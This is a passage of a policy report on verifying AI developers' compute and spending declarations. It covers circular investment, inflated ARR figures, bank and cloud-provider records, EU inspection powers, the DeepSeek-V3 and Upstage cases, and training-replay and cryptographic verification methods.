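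Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, argues that these arrangements artificially create some of the demand for computing that companies use to justify building more data centres. She wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make cloud companies publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from firms they hold a stake in. This would be useful because nobody outside these companies can measure the effect without that figure. Lee gives no estimate of the effect and accepts that some of the demand is genuine.

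The Anthropic figures suggest investors' money pays for only part of the computing. Amazon's $18 billion investment, plus the $15 billion it may add, would cover 30% of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon by 2036. The rest has to come from customers and other investors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude on their cloud platforms, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reselling makes the companies even more dependent on each other, but most of the money from these sales comes from customers outside these companies.

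Circular financing does not affect a compute threshold, since a chip performs the same number of operations whoever pays for it, but it matters more for capital and spending. A funder who wants to know what a startup can afford should ask for the cash received, the fair value of any credits, and the amount the startup must spend with its own investors.

### CoreWeave's £1 billion in the UK

Governments also publicise companies' own investment figures. In May 2024, CoreWeave (2024), an American compute provider, announced that its expansion in the UK "represents a £1 billion investment". It had opened an office in London as its European headquarters and planned to open two data centres that year. A UK government press release repeated the figure, and CoreWeave's announcement included praise for the investment from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The £1 billion could have been money already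 spent, money under contract or spending planned over several years.

The description of the data centres was also easy to misread. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the investment would bring two new ones, BusinessCloud reported. SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave to open two UK data centers as part of £1B investment* (2024) said the facilities "will be built". They opened in Crawley and the London Docklands in late 2024, with the partners Digital Realty and Global Switch, according to Capacity Media's *CoreWeave’s £1bn UK investment expands with new data centre*. Both partners rent out data centre space, so CoreWeave probably put its own chips into their buildings. If so, the extra computing power would still be real, but much of the money would have gone on imported chips and rent instead of construction.

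Later announcements made the total harder to follow. In October 2024, CoreWeave announced plans for another £750 million. The UK government's *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres* included the company in a £6.3 billion total for four American firms. In September 2025, CoreWeave announced £1.5 billion, according to I-Connect007's *CoreWeave Posts £1.5 Billion Commitment to Power UK AI Innovation and Growth*. The three announcements add up to £3.25 billion, but UKTN (2025) put the company's total at £2.5 billion. The £750 million was probably part of the £1.5 billion, so anyone adding up the press releases would have counted it twice.

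The Guardian later questioned the government's wider claims about AI investment, including whether the money was real and the data centres new. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in March 2026 in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. He said the figures described a pipeline of projects at different stages, and nobody was claiming the UK already had £68 billion of data centres in operation. He pointed to live data centres in Lancashire and building work in the north-east. This is a fair description of a pipeline, but in 2024 the government said CoreWeave was "investing" £1 billion, which many readers would take to mean the money was already being spent.

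*UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reports that investment in UK digital infrastructure was £11.2 billion in 2025, 4% less than the year before. At that rate, it would take about six years to invest £68 billion, even if every pound went to the announced projects. The official £11.2 billion figure is three times what the statistics office's old measure showed, so figures for actual spending also depend on how investment is defined.

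Some headline figures include money that nobody has pledged. The government said that an AI growth zone in north-east England, the planned site of OpenAI's Stargate UK project, would attract up to £30 billion. Only £10 billion of this was a firm investment, made by the investment company Blackstone in a separate project, according to 고's article *오픈AI '스타게이트 UK' 실체 논란* for the South Korean news agency Newspim. The other £20 billion was the government's estimate of the cost of building data centres on the site. OpenAI paused its project in April 2026, though the government says the zone is still going ahead. Hunt (2026) reported in *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the ‘gun to the head’ meeting* that another startup, AI Pathfinder, had raised just over £100 million for a £15 billion project before it collapsed.

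### Annual recurring revenue

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is usually the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, according to The Information. If customers paid a startup $1 million in subscriptions last month, its ARR is $12 million, even if it had no customers the month before. Fortune (2025) reports that the measure became popular with subscription software companies in the 2000s, when investors widely trusted it. ARR works best when customers sign up for a year or more and seldom leave.

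Many AI companies charge by use, so last month's revenue may not recur. ARR also magnifies short-term changes. Fortune mentions Cluely, a startup that claimed to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in one week. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that even Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own compute commitments run to billions of dollars.

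Palazzolo explains in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* that contracted ARR also includes the yearly value of signed contracts for products the startup hasn't delivered yet. This can be a useful forecast if the startup labels it clearly. But suppose a customer signs a three-year contract for $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $9 million in the third. A startup that reports this as $9 million of recurring revenue is reporting nine times what the customer pays now, and the customer might cancel before the third year.

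In April 2026, Scott Stevenson, founder of the legal AI company Spellbook, called contracted annual recurring revenue (ARR) "a huge scam in AI startups". He was objecting to companies that report contracted sums as today's revenue, according to *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics* (lesbarclays, 2026). Later that month, Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, posted definitions of ARR, letters of intent and contracted revenue to help founders avoid overstating their figures, according to *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* (Walker, 2026). In October, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported that founders and investors were still asking whether startups separate active business from contracts that have produced no sales.

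Palazzolo writes in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* that some startups have also counted one-off consulting fees as recurring revenue. All this shows that the problem is well known in the industry, but not how common it is.

### Recurring revenue and legal thresholds

California's threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in gross revenues for the preceding calendar year, so ARR doesn't count. Suppose a developer earns $5 million in January and its monthly revenue rises by $5 million each month, reaching $60 million in December. It also has signed contracts worth $180 million a year that start later. Its revenue for the year is $390 million, which is below the threshold. But it could report ARR of $720 million by multiplying December's revenue by 12, or $900 million by also including the signed contracts.

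| Measure at the end of December | Amount | Compared with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the calendar year | $390 million | Below |
| ARR | $720 million | Above |
| Contracted ARR | $900 million | Above |

The developer could advertise $900 million to investors and correctly conclude that it is not a large developer in California. A regulator who saw the advertisement would have good reason to ask for the monthly figures but no proof that the developer had crossed the threshold.

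The gap can be much larger. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. A company with the same growth and a tenth of the revenue would be earning about $4.6 billion a year, but its 2025 revenue would be $460 million, so it would stay below the threshold for all of 2026.

Payment in advance causes a similar problem. If a customer pays Specimen $60 million for three years of access to its model, Specimen has $60 million in cash but normally records only $20 million of revenue a year. The rest is a liability until Specimen delivers the service. If the FRONTIER Act's "gross revenues" follow ordinary accounting, this contract would take two and a half years to bring Specimen to the bill's $50 million revenue threshold. Investors and reporters might quote the full $60 million from the day the customer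 signs.

Accounts can show signed contracts without counting them as revenue. Anthropic's filing lists its remaining performance obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). These are an accounting measure of what the company still has to deliver under customer contracts. The timing of the revenue depends partly on how much customers use the product. A new developer could also report its signed contracts separately from revenue.

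A developer's revenue from sales through a reseller may or may not include the reseller's share. Suppose customers pay $550 million for a developer's model through a cloud platform, which keeps 20% and passes on $440 million. Under ordinary accounting, the developer records the full $550 million if it controls the service before the customer gets it, and otherwise only the $440 million. It could therefore be above or below California's threshold, depending on its contract with the platform. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' fees as sales and marketing costs, so it doesn't subtract them from revenue.

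## How can a declaration be checked against records and outside evidence?

A new AI developer without audited accounts still leaves records with other companies. Its bank has a list of its payments, its compute provider has bills and usage data, and the data centre has electricity meter readings. An outsider who compares several of these records can judge whether a declaration is plausible, even though none of them contains a training-compute figure. The cheapest checks mostly concern money, while checks on the computing itself cost more and usually need another company's help.

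### Bank statements and share registers

Specimen AI, the invented company with the $1 billion funding round, could quickly provide its bank statements. They would show $500 million arriving from investors, $100 million going to a compute provider, $150 million to a chip seller, and $60 million to employees and others. This is good evidence of the cash it raised and spent. The statements would not show the $80 million of cloud credits Specimen used, because no money moved. They would also leave out the $500 million it still owes under its compute contract and any account it didn't disclose. Digital statements are easy to alter, so a careful checker would get them directly from the bank.

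A share register lists a company's owners and how many shares each has. Suppose Specimen sold its shares at $100 each. The venture funds would have five million shares, which matches the $500 million in the bank. The cloud company would have two million shares and no matching deposit, so a checker would ask for the agreement on credits. But the register wouldn't show side agreements, such as a promise to spend the money on the investor's own cloud.

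### Contracts and invoices

A compute contract shows the price, the type of chip and how much capacity the customer has reserved. The invoices show how much capacity the provider has charged for so far. A checker can use both to compare a compute claim with a payment.

If a developer declares that it trained on 4,000 chips for 70 days, it is claiming 6.72 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, its invoices should come to about $13.4 million. If its bank statements show only $6 million going to the provider, it may have used credits, negotiated a discount or left some bills unpaid, or it may have exaggerated the run. The first three explanations would each leave a document that the checker can ask for.

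Invoices are weaker evidence that a declaration is complete, because a developer can leave out a second provider. A checker can look through a full year of bank payments for other companies that sell computing, but this won't reveal a provider that the developer paid entirely in credits or shares. Invoices also can't show what the chips were used for.

### Asking the compute provider directly

Auditors often ask a client's bank to confirm a balance directly to them, so that the client can't change the answer. A checker could likewise ask a developer's compute provider to confirm the GPU-hours it billed each month, the type of chip, any credits the developer used and the amount the developer still owes. This takes little more work than reading the invoices and would expose a forged one.

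A cloud provider normally needs the customer's consent to share its bills with an auditor, because they are confidential. The provider may also have a financial stake in the customer. Google invested in Ineffable Intelligence and sells it computing power, so it gains if Ineffable looks successful. A large cloud company would probably not risk its reputation by lying to an auditor for one startup, but a small provider that depends on a single customer might be more tempted.

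### What a provider can see without reading the customer's data

Compute providers also have technical records of how customers use their chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using these records to enforce AI rules. They argued that regulators relied too much on reports from AI companies, which have growing reasons to obscure what they are doing. They compared compute providers with banks, which identify their customers, keep records and ask about suspicious transactions.

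The table summarises their view of what providers could find out.

| Question | Can the provider answer it without seeing code or data? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with a rigorous process for large customers |
| Is the customer training a large model or running a finished one? | Probably, for large pre-training and inference jobs |
| How many operations did the job take? | Yes, as an estimate, for the same kinds of jobs |
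| What data did the customer train on, and did it run a particular safety test? | No |

Pre-training typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls with demand. A cloud provider can see this difference without opening the developer's files. It can also estimate total compute with the same hardware-based formula a developer would use. The provider's estimate is more useful to a regulator because the provider can measure utilisation directly instead of inferring it from the developer's model and token counts.

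Usage records could also show whether a customer trained one large model or several smaller ones, which a bill can't. A customer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would get the same bill for one model above the EU threshold of 10^25 as for four models of 7.5 × 10^24 each, all below it. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer tell the provider what it used the computing for, and that the provider check this against its records. A provider could also refuse to rent out enough chips for a very large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

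Providers could protect customers' privacy by giving regulators only overall totals on request and keeping the details confidential unless they were needed for an investigation. Spot checks might be enough for lower-risk customers, with continuous monitoring for others.

The proposal has two large gaps. First, a developer can split its work among several providers, each of which sees only a part, so someone has to combine their reports in a standard format. Second, some developers run their own data centres. The authors want the rules to cover them too, but those reports would again be self-declared. The conclusions about feasibility also rest on an analysis of the data that providers already collect. The authors didn't test whether a provider could catch a customer trying to disguise a training run, which they list as an open problem.

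### Chips, buildings and electricity

A developer that owns its chips gets no bill from a compute provider, but it should have the seller's invoices, delivery records and a list of serial numbers. Together, these are good evidence that it obtained the chips. The number of chips also limits how much computing the developer could have done on them. For example, 2,000 chips can't provide more than about 17.5 million GPU-hours in a year, so a developer that owns 2,000 and declares 25 million must have rented the rest or made a mistake. Purchase records can't show whether the developer turned the chips on, or whether it has since sold them or lent them to a partner.

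An inspector who visits the data centre can count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the purchase records, which makes it much harder to invent a cluster. This is also the most expensive check here because it requires travel and someone who knows the equipment, and it needs the building owner's permission. A visit in June reveals little about what the machines did in March, and the chips in one hall may belong to several tenants.

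Electricity records can be used to check past computing. Suppose each of the 4,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Over 70 days, the cluster would use about 9.4 gigawatt-hours. If the meter recorded only 3 gigawatt-hours, the developer can't have run all those chips there for that long. If it recorded 20 gigawatt-hours, the developer may have understated its run, or other tenants may have used the difference. Meter readings are therefore more useful for detecting overstated claims than understated ones, unless the developer is the building's only tenant.

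Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule that has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use since 2024. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100 chips with their servers, so a site that trains large models would be well above the threshold. The figures cover a whole site for a year, so they are a rough guide to any one tenant's use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then check one figure against the other.

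### What became of the American rules for compute providers

Nearly all of these checks depend on the developer's consent unless a law gives someone the power to demand the records. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for compute providers. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal seems to have stalled. The policy database AGORA listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

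A second proposal covered American developers too. In September 2024, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed requiring quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Developers would also have reported their plans for the next six months, and BIS would have followed up with questions. The proposal carried out an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the proposal has probably lapsed.

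In November 2026, BIS returned to compute providers, this time because of chip rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips but appeared able to rent them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for military use.

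The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are. If a data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, but that BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027 and could still change it.

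This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which could help a regulator trace a developer's affiliates. The rule is less useful for checking training compute, because it limits how fast the chips can calculate, not how many operations they complete. A customer with 750 H100s at 40% utilisation would need almost 13 months to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach the American one. The rule also doesn't require data centres to report a customer's total compute. For a British or Californian startup with no owners in the listed countries, these records would show little beyond its identity.

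State attorneys general can normally demand documents once they open an investigation into a suspected breach of California's or New York's law, but they need some reason to open one. A funder can get evidence more easily by making the right to contact the firm's bank and compute provider a condition of the grant.

### The EU's power to demand records

The EU has a more direct power over developers. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. It could ask how a firm calculated its training compute and request the invoices and usage logs behind the figure. An incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

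Article 91 covers companies that provide AI models and doesn't mention companies that rent out chips. If officials suspected that a startup had altered its invoices, they would probably have to ask the startup to get confirmation from its compute provider, or rely on the provider to help voluntarily. This is a weakness because the provider has the most independent evidence for the startup's reported figures.

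The Commission can also inspect a model by requesting access to source code, the model's parameters and the computers that host it, under a procedure set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. Officials could then count the parameters themselves and would need only the number of training tokens to use the model-based formula. Access to the hosting computers would help less, because the developer may have trained the model on other machines.

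These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office used them within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

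The Commission sent one set of requests, about safety and security, to developers including some of the most advanced. It sent the other, about copyright and training data summaries, to more than 30 companies that had not published those summaries. Public accounts of the requests don't mention training compute or spending. The Commission may have asked about compute privately, but so far there is no public case of it using these powers to check a compute figure.

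Mondaq reports that the companies in the second group had also stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission describes such talks as its first choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). A young firm unsure of its compute estimate would therefore probably do better to contact the AI Office early than to wait for a formal letter. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which a small team could mistake for an optional survey. Companies may ignore a simple request for certain AI systems, but under Article 91 the provider of a model "shall supply" the information.

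### DeepSeek-V3: a declaration that adds up

Outsiders with no power to demand records can sometimes check a declaration if the developer publishes enough detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek was less than two years old when it released its *DeepSeek-V3* model in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports the following figures for training the model on Nvidia H800 chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
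|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pre-training should have taken about 54 days. This matches its statement that the stage took less than two months.

A reader can also check the declared GPU-hours against the compute needed to train the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the declared 2.788 million GPU-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, about 10^15 operations per second, so the chips ran at about a third of that peak. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers,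 and the same rate is about a sixth of the 8-bit peak.

A third is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%, but that range is so wide that any declaration between about 1.5 million and 4.6 million GPU-hours would have passed the same test. Comparing DeepSeek with similar runs gives a narrower answer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives about 6 million for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. The South Korean company Upstage declares 2 million for a newer model in *Solar Open2 250B*.

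| Model | Declared GPU-hours | Compute from the formula (FLOP) | Share of the chip's 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 34% |
| Apertus-70B | About 6 million (H200) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 29% |
| Solar Open2 250B | 2 million (B200) | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 7% |

DeepSeek's declaration looked suspicious to some people because Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours for a model that performed about as well or worse. The table shows that Meta's model uses 11 times as many parameters for each token and took nearly 12 times as many operations to train, which could explain the difference. The chips worked at almost the same speed in both runs, so DeepSeek didn't need an implausibly efficient cluster to reach its figure.

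The B200's peak is about 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 20% of that rate, pre-training would have taken about 700,000 GPU-hours, not the 2 million that Upstage declared. Upstage may have counted later training stages or experiments in the hours, while its 12 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. The chips may also have run less efficiently on this model's design. A checker should ask what the 2 million hours include, but the gap isn't evidence of a false declaration.

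*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer hours than DeepSeek declared. It assumed 20 tokens for each of the model's 671 billion total parameters, or 13.4 trillion tokens, instead of using DeepSeek's token count. Researchers developed this rule for dense models, so the close match may be partly luck. The paper predicted a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. A declared cost can therefore be off by a factor of two even when everyone agrees on the GPU-hours.

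All these checks are good at catching a firm that invents one number, but much worse at catching one that adjusts all its numbers together. DeepSeek published its model, so anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders can't count the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had really used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.6 million GPU-hours, and had halved both figures in its declaration, the chips' apparent speed would be the same and the figures would still be consistent. Only usage logs, bills or electricity records could reveal the change.

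Declared GPU-hours may not have been metered either. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives about 258,048 hours for the reinforcement learning of another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, on 512 chips over three weeks, which is exactly 512 chips times 24 hours times 21 days. The developer seems to have multiplied the number of chips by the hours in three weeks. This is a reasonable estimate, but it would not account for any interruptions.

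### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated that its total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Its published figures therefore can't show what it cost to develop the model. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and the total doesn't list the R1 model's compute separately.

The $2 per hour is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own. If it bought the 2,048 chips at, say, $25,000 each, it paid about $51 million, nine times the declared cost of the run, and could then use them for other models. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of development expenditure, a developer would count the whole $51 million as well as the experiments and salaries. DeepSeek could correctly declare $5.6 million as the cost of a training run and a far larger amount as its spending. The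 $5.6 million is not evidence that the company was cheap to run or that it owned only 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek had some reason to be discreet about its hardware. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, its chief executive had said that money was not a problem for the company but bans on advanced chips were. Purchase records and a site visit would be the obvious ways to check how many chips it had, but a foreign regulator would be unlikely to get either.

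### How Upstage answered its critics

The South Korean government had selected Upstage's model Solar Open 100B for a project whose participants had to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyeon, the head of a rival AI company, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found a 96.8% similarity between certain parameters of the two models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

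The claim mattered for compute as well as originality, because a company that starts from someone else's parameters needs much less training of its own. If the claim were true, Upstage would have been taking credit for Zhipu's computing. But the similarity was weak evidence, because Ko had compared LayerNorm parameters, a small set that keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. These often start from the same values and can look alike even in models that different companies trained separately.

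Upstage responded the next day by showing its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 invited people from industry and government at a briefing in Seoul, which about 2,000 others watched online, Digital Today reports. A training log records how a model's errors fall during a run, and checkpoints are copies of the model saved during the run. A model that starts from random parameters makes many errors at first, while a copied one normally makes far fewer. The dispute ended with an official apology but also led to calls for a proper verification system, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*.

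Training records like these are stronger evidence than a press release because faking them requires producing a series of consistent checkpoints. They are also easy for the developer to show, since it usually saves them anyway. But Upstage chose what to present, and the audience at a briefing has little time to test it. Logs from one run also don't show other runs or what the company paid for them.

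Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the company had trained the model on chips from the government-supported project, according to Asia Business Daily. If the operator of those chips kept usage records, officials could compare the dates, number of chips and GPU-hours in them with Upstage's own logs.

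## Can the computation itself be verified?

Bills and usage records can show that a developer had enough chips for the training run it declared, but not what the chips calculated. Several methods check the calculation itself. For example, repeating random samples of the training would probably cost a cooperative developer no more than a few percent of its computing bill. All of these methods are better at confirming a declared run than at showing that the developer left nothing out.

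### Declared runs and missing runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can break the EU's reporting rules. It can report too little compute for a model, or fail to report a large run at all. An official who doubts a reported figure can ask for the records behind it and look for contradictions. An unreported run gives the official no figure to check, so ruling one out requires a list of every large group of chips the developer could have used and an explanation of what each group was doing.

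Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, divide the job into four checks. A verifier has to confirm that:

- the declared work took place as described
- it had the properties the rules require
- known data centres did no other large job
- no large data centre is missing from the list

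A dishonest developer would cheat where it is least likely to be caught, so its chance of being caught depends mainly on the weakest check. If a verifier had a 99% chance of spotting a false description but a 20% chance of noticing a hidden data centre, the developer would hide a data centre and have about a 20% chance of being caught.

Regulators have few ways to verify computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the US executive order that President Trump revoked, and the UK's voluntary testing. All three relied on self-reported compute figures, and none had an independent technical way to confirm them or detect an unreported run. The European Commission's new inspection powers help a little, because officials can now count a declared model's parameters.

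Ansari also rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows the ones most relevant to compute figures.

| Method | Rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers' billing and usage records | Ready now | Each provider sees only its own machines |
| Data centre inspections | Ready now | They need a lot of staff and can't be continuous |
| Software that recognises training from usage data | Ready now if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
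| Power monitoring | Ready now for rough detection | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
| Signed records of a chip's work | Needs research | Training uses many chips at once |
| Proofs of training | Needs research | No efficient method with proven security |
| Secure operation counters inside chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

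The methods that would give the best evidence are mostly the least ready to use, and those that are ready can give misleading results. In tests on ten types of model, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But if 10 of a cloud provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would wrongly flag about 50 jobs as training.

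Erben and colleagues propose two checks on declared figures that need no new equipment. A regulator could compare the compute estimates based on chips and on model size, and treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. This is feasible under existing law, but it would miss a fivefold understatement, and a developer could falsify both estimates together. The regulator could also test the finished model and estimate from its performance how much compute it probably needed. A startup with unusually good data or methods would look suspicious under this test, so the result could justify questions but not a penalty.

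### Repeating parts of the training

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data and its parameters change slightly. Someone with the right records can repeat a few of these steps and see whether the result matches. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure for this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments with the same number of steps. For each segment, it saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the data batches used and the parameters at the end.
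2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of these records and publishes it. Changing any record later would change the fingerprint.
3. A random draw then picks the segments to check. The draw happens after the developer has published the fingerprint, so the developer can't know in advance which segments it needs to get right.
4. The verifier confirms that the records match the fingerprint, loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the steps with the same data. It measures how far its result is from the recorded one, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

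The comparison has to allow for small differences. According to *OVIG* (2026), it is hard to get exactly the same numbers twice from a training system optimised for speed, and forcing exact repetition can raise costs or alter the training. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of a false record.

How much the verifier must check depends on how small a falsehood it wants to catch. Suppose the developer with 4,000 chips divides its 70-day run into 1,000 segments, each covering about 100 minutes of training and 6,720 GPU-hours. The figures in the table are for a test that always detects a false segment.

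| False share of the run | Segments needed for a 95% chance of catching it | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 60,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 195,000 | $390,000 |
| 1% | About 260 | 1.75 million | $3.5 million |

The whole run cost about $13.4 million, so nine segments add less than 1% to the cost. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so there is no reason to pay for the option in the last row just to check a compute figure.

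Storage is a smaller expense. A checkpoint of this developer's 160-billion-parameter model would take about 2.2 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training. Storing a thousand checkpoints would cost about $45,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. *SciCheck* saves space by holding a draw after each epoch, a full pass through the training data, and deleting the segments not picked. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so they would need more frequent draws. With weekly draws, this developer would store about 100 checkpoints at a time, plus those already picked, for around $5,000 a month.

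Moving the data can be a bigger problem than storing it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) calls an earlier system impractical at scale because that system constantly streams parts of the parameter updates out of the training run. The paper's own method also repeats randomly sampled training steps, but it streams less data during the other steps.

If the records pass verification, the verifier can calculate the compute from the code and the data. It can also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the first begins with random parameters. A startup that had secretly built on someone else's model would fail the random-start test, so a check like this could have settled the dispute over Upstage's model more firmly than a public briefing. However, the verifier takes the training data as given, so if the developer generated it with another model, the compute for that needs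 a separate check.

Researchers have found ways to fake training records and can defend against some of these methods. This is partly why Ansari says proofs of training still need research. A regulator facing a determined cheat would need more certainty than a grant office checking a willing applicant. The applicant's side of the procedure uses ordinary tools.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange, because a verifier needs the code, data and parameters to repeat the training, and these are usually the developer's most valuable secrets. One proposal is to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to do.

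### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would solve the confidentiality problem by letting a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The developer's software turns each training step into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that the secret parameters and data satisfy them. The verifier needs only the proof and some public information, such as fingerprints of the model and data.

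Proofs take far longer to produce than to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) measured both times for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds and 24 gigabytes of memory in the smaller of two settings, and 31.2 seconds and 38 gigabytes in the larger. Proving 10,000 steps in the smaller setting would take about 47 hours, while a laptop could check a combined proof of that many steps in 0.13 seconds.

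That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but not for training a large model from scratch. The measurements used texts of 2,048 tokens. If each step covers one such text, a run on 10 trillion tokens needs nearly 5 billion steps. Proving an update to all of a model's parameters also takes about ten times as much work as proving the light version. One machine at that speed would need about 26,000 years, or 230 million hours. Training the 160-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6.72 million GPU-hours, so the proof would take far more computing time than the training. This estimate is crude because proving time also depends on the size of the model.

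*OVIG* calls current proof systems costly and hard to use for routine training of large models. *Training Witnesses* notes that proofs of the training process have so far covered only tiny or simple networks.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires less computation because it proves a finished model's performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, an auditor picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. This could expose a startup that advertises a better model than it has. But neither the proof's content nor the computation needed to produce it depends on how long the model took to train, so the proof can't support a compute figure.

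### Signed records from chips

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer approved its basic software, then uses the key to sign a report identifying itself and the software it is running. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. The H100 already has these features, so a startup could use such a report to show that it rented genuine H100s, although the report doesn't include how many operations they performed.

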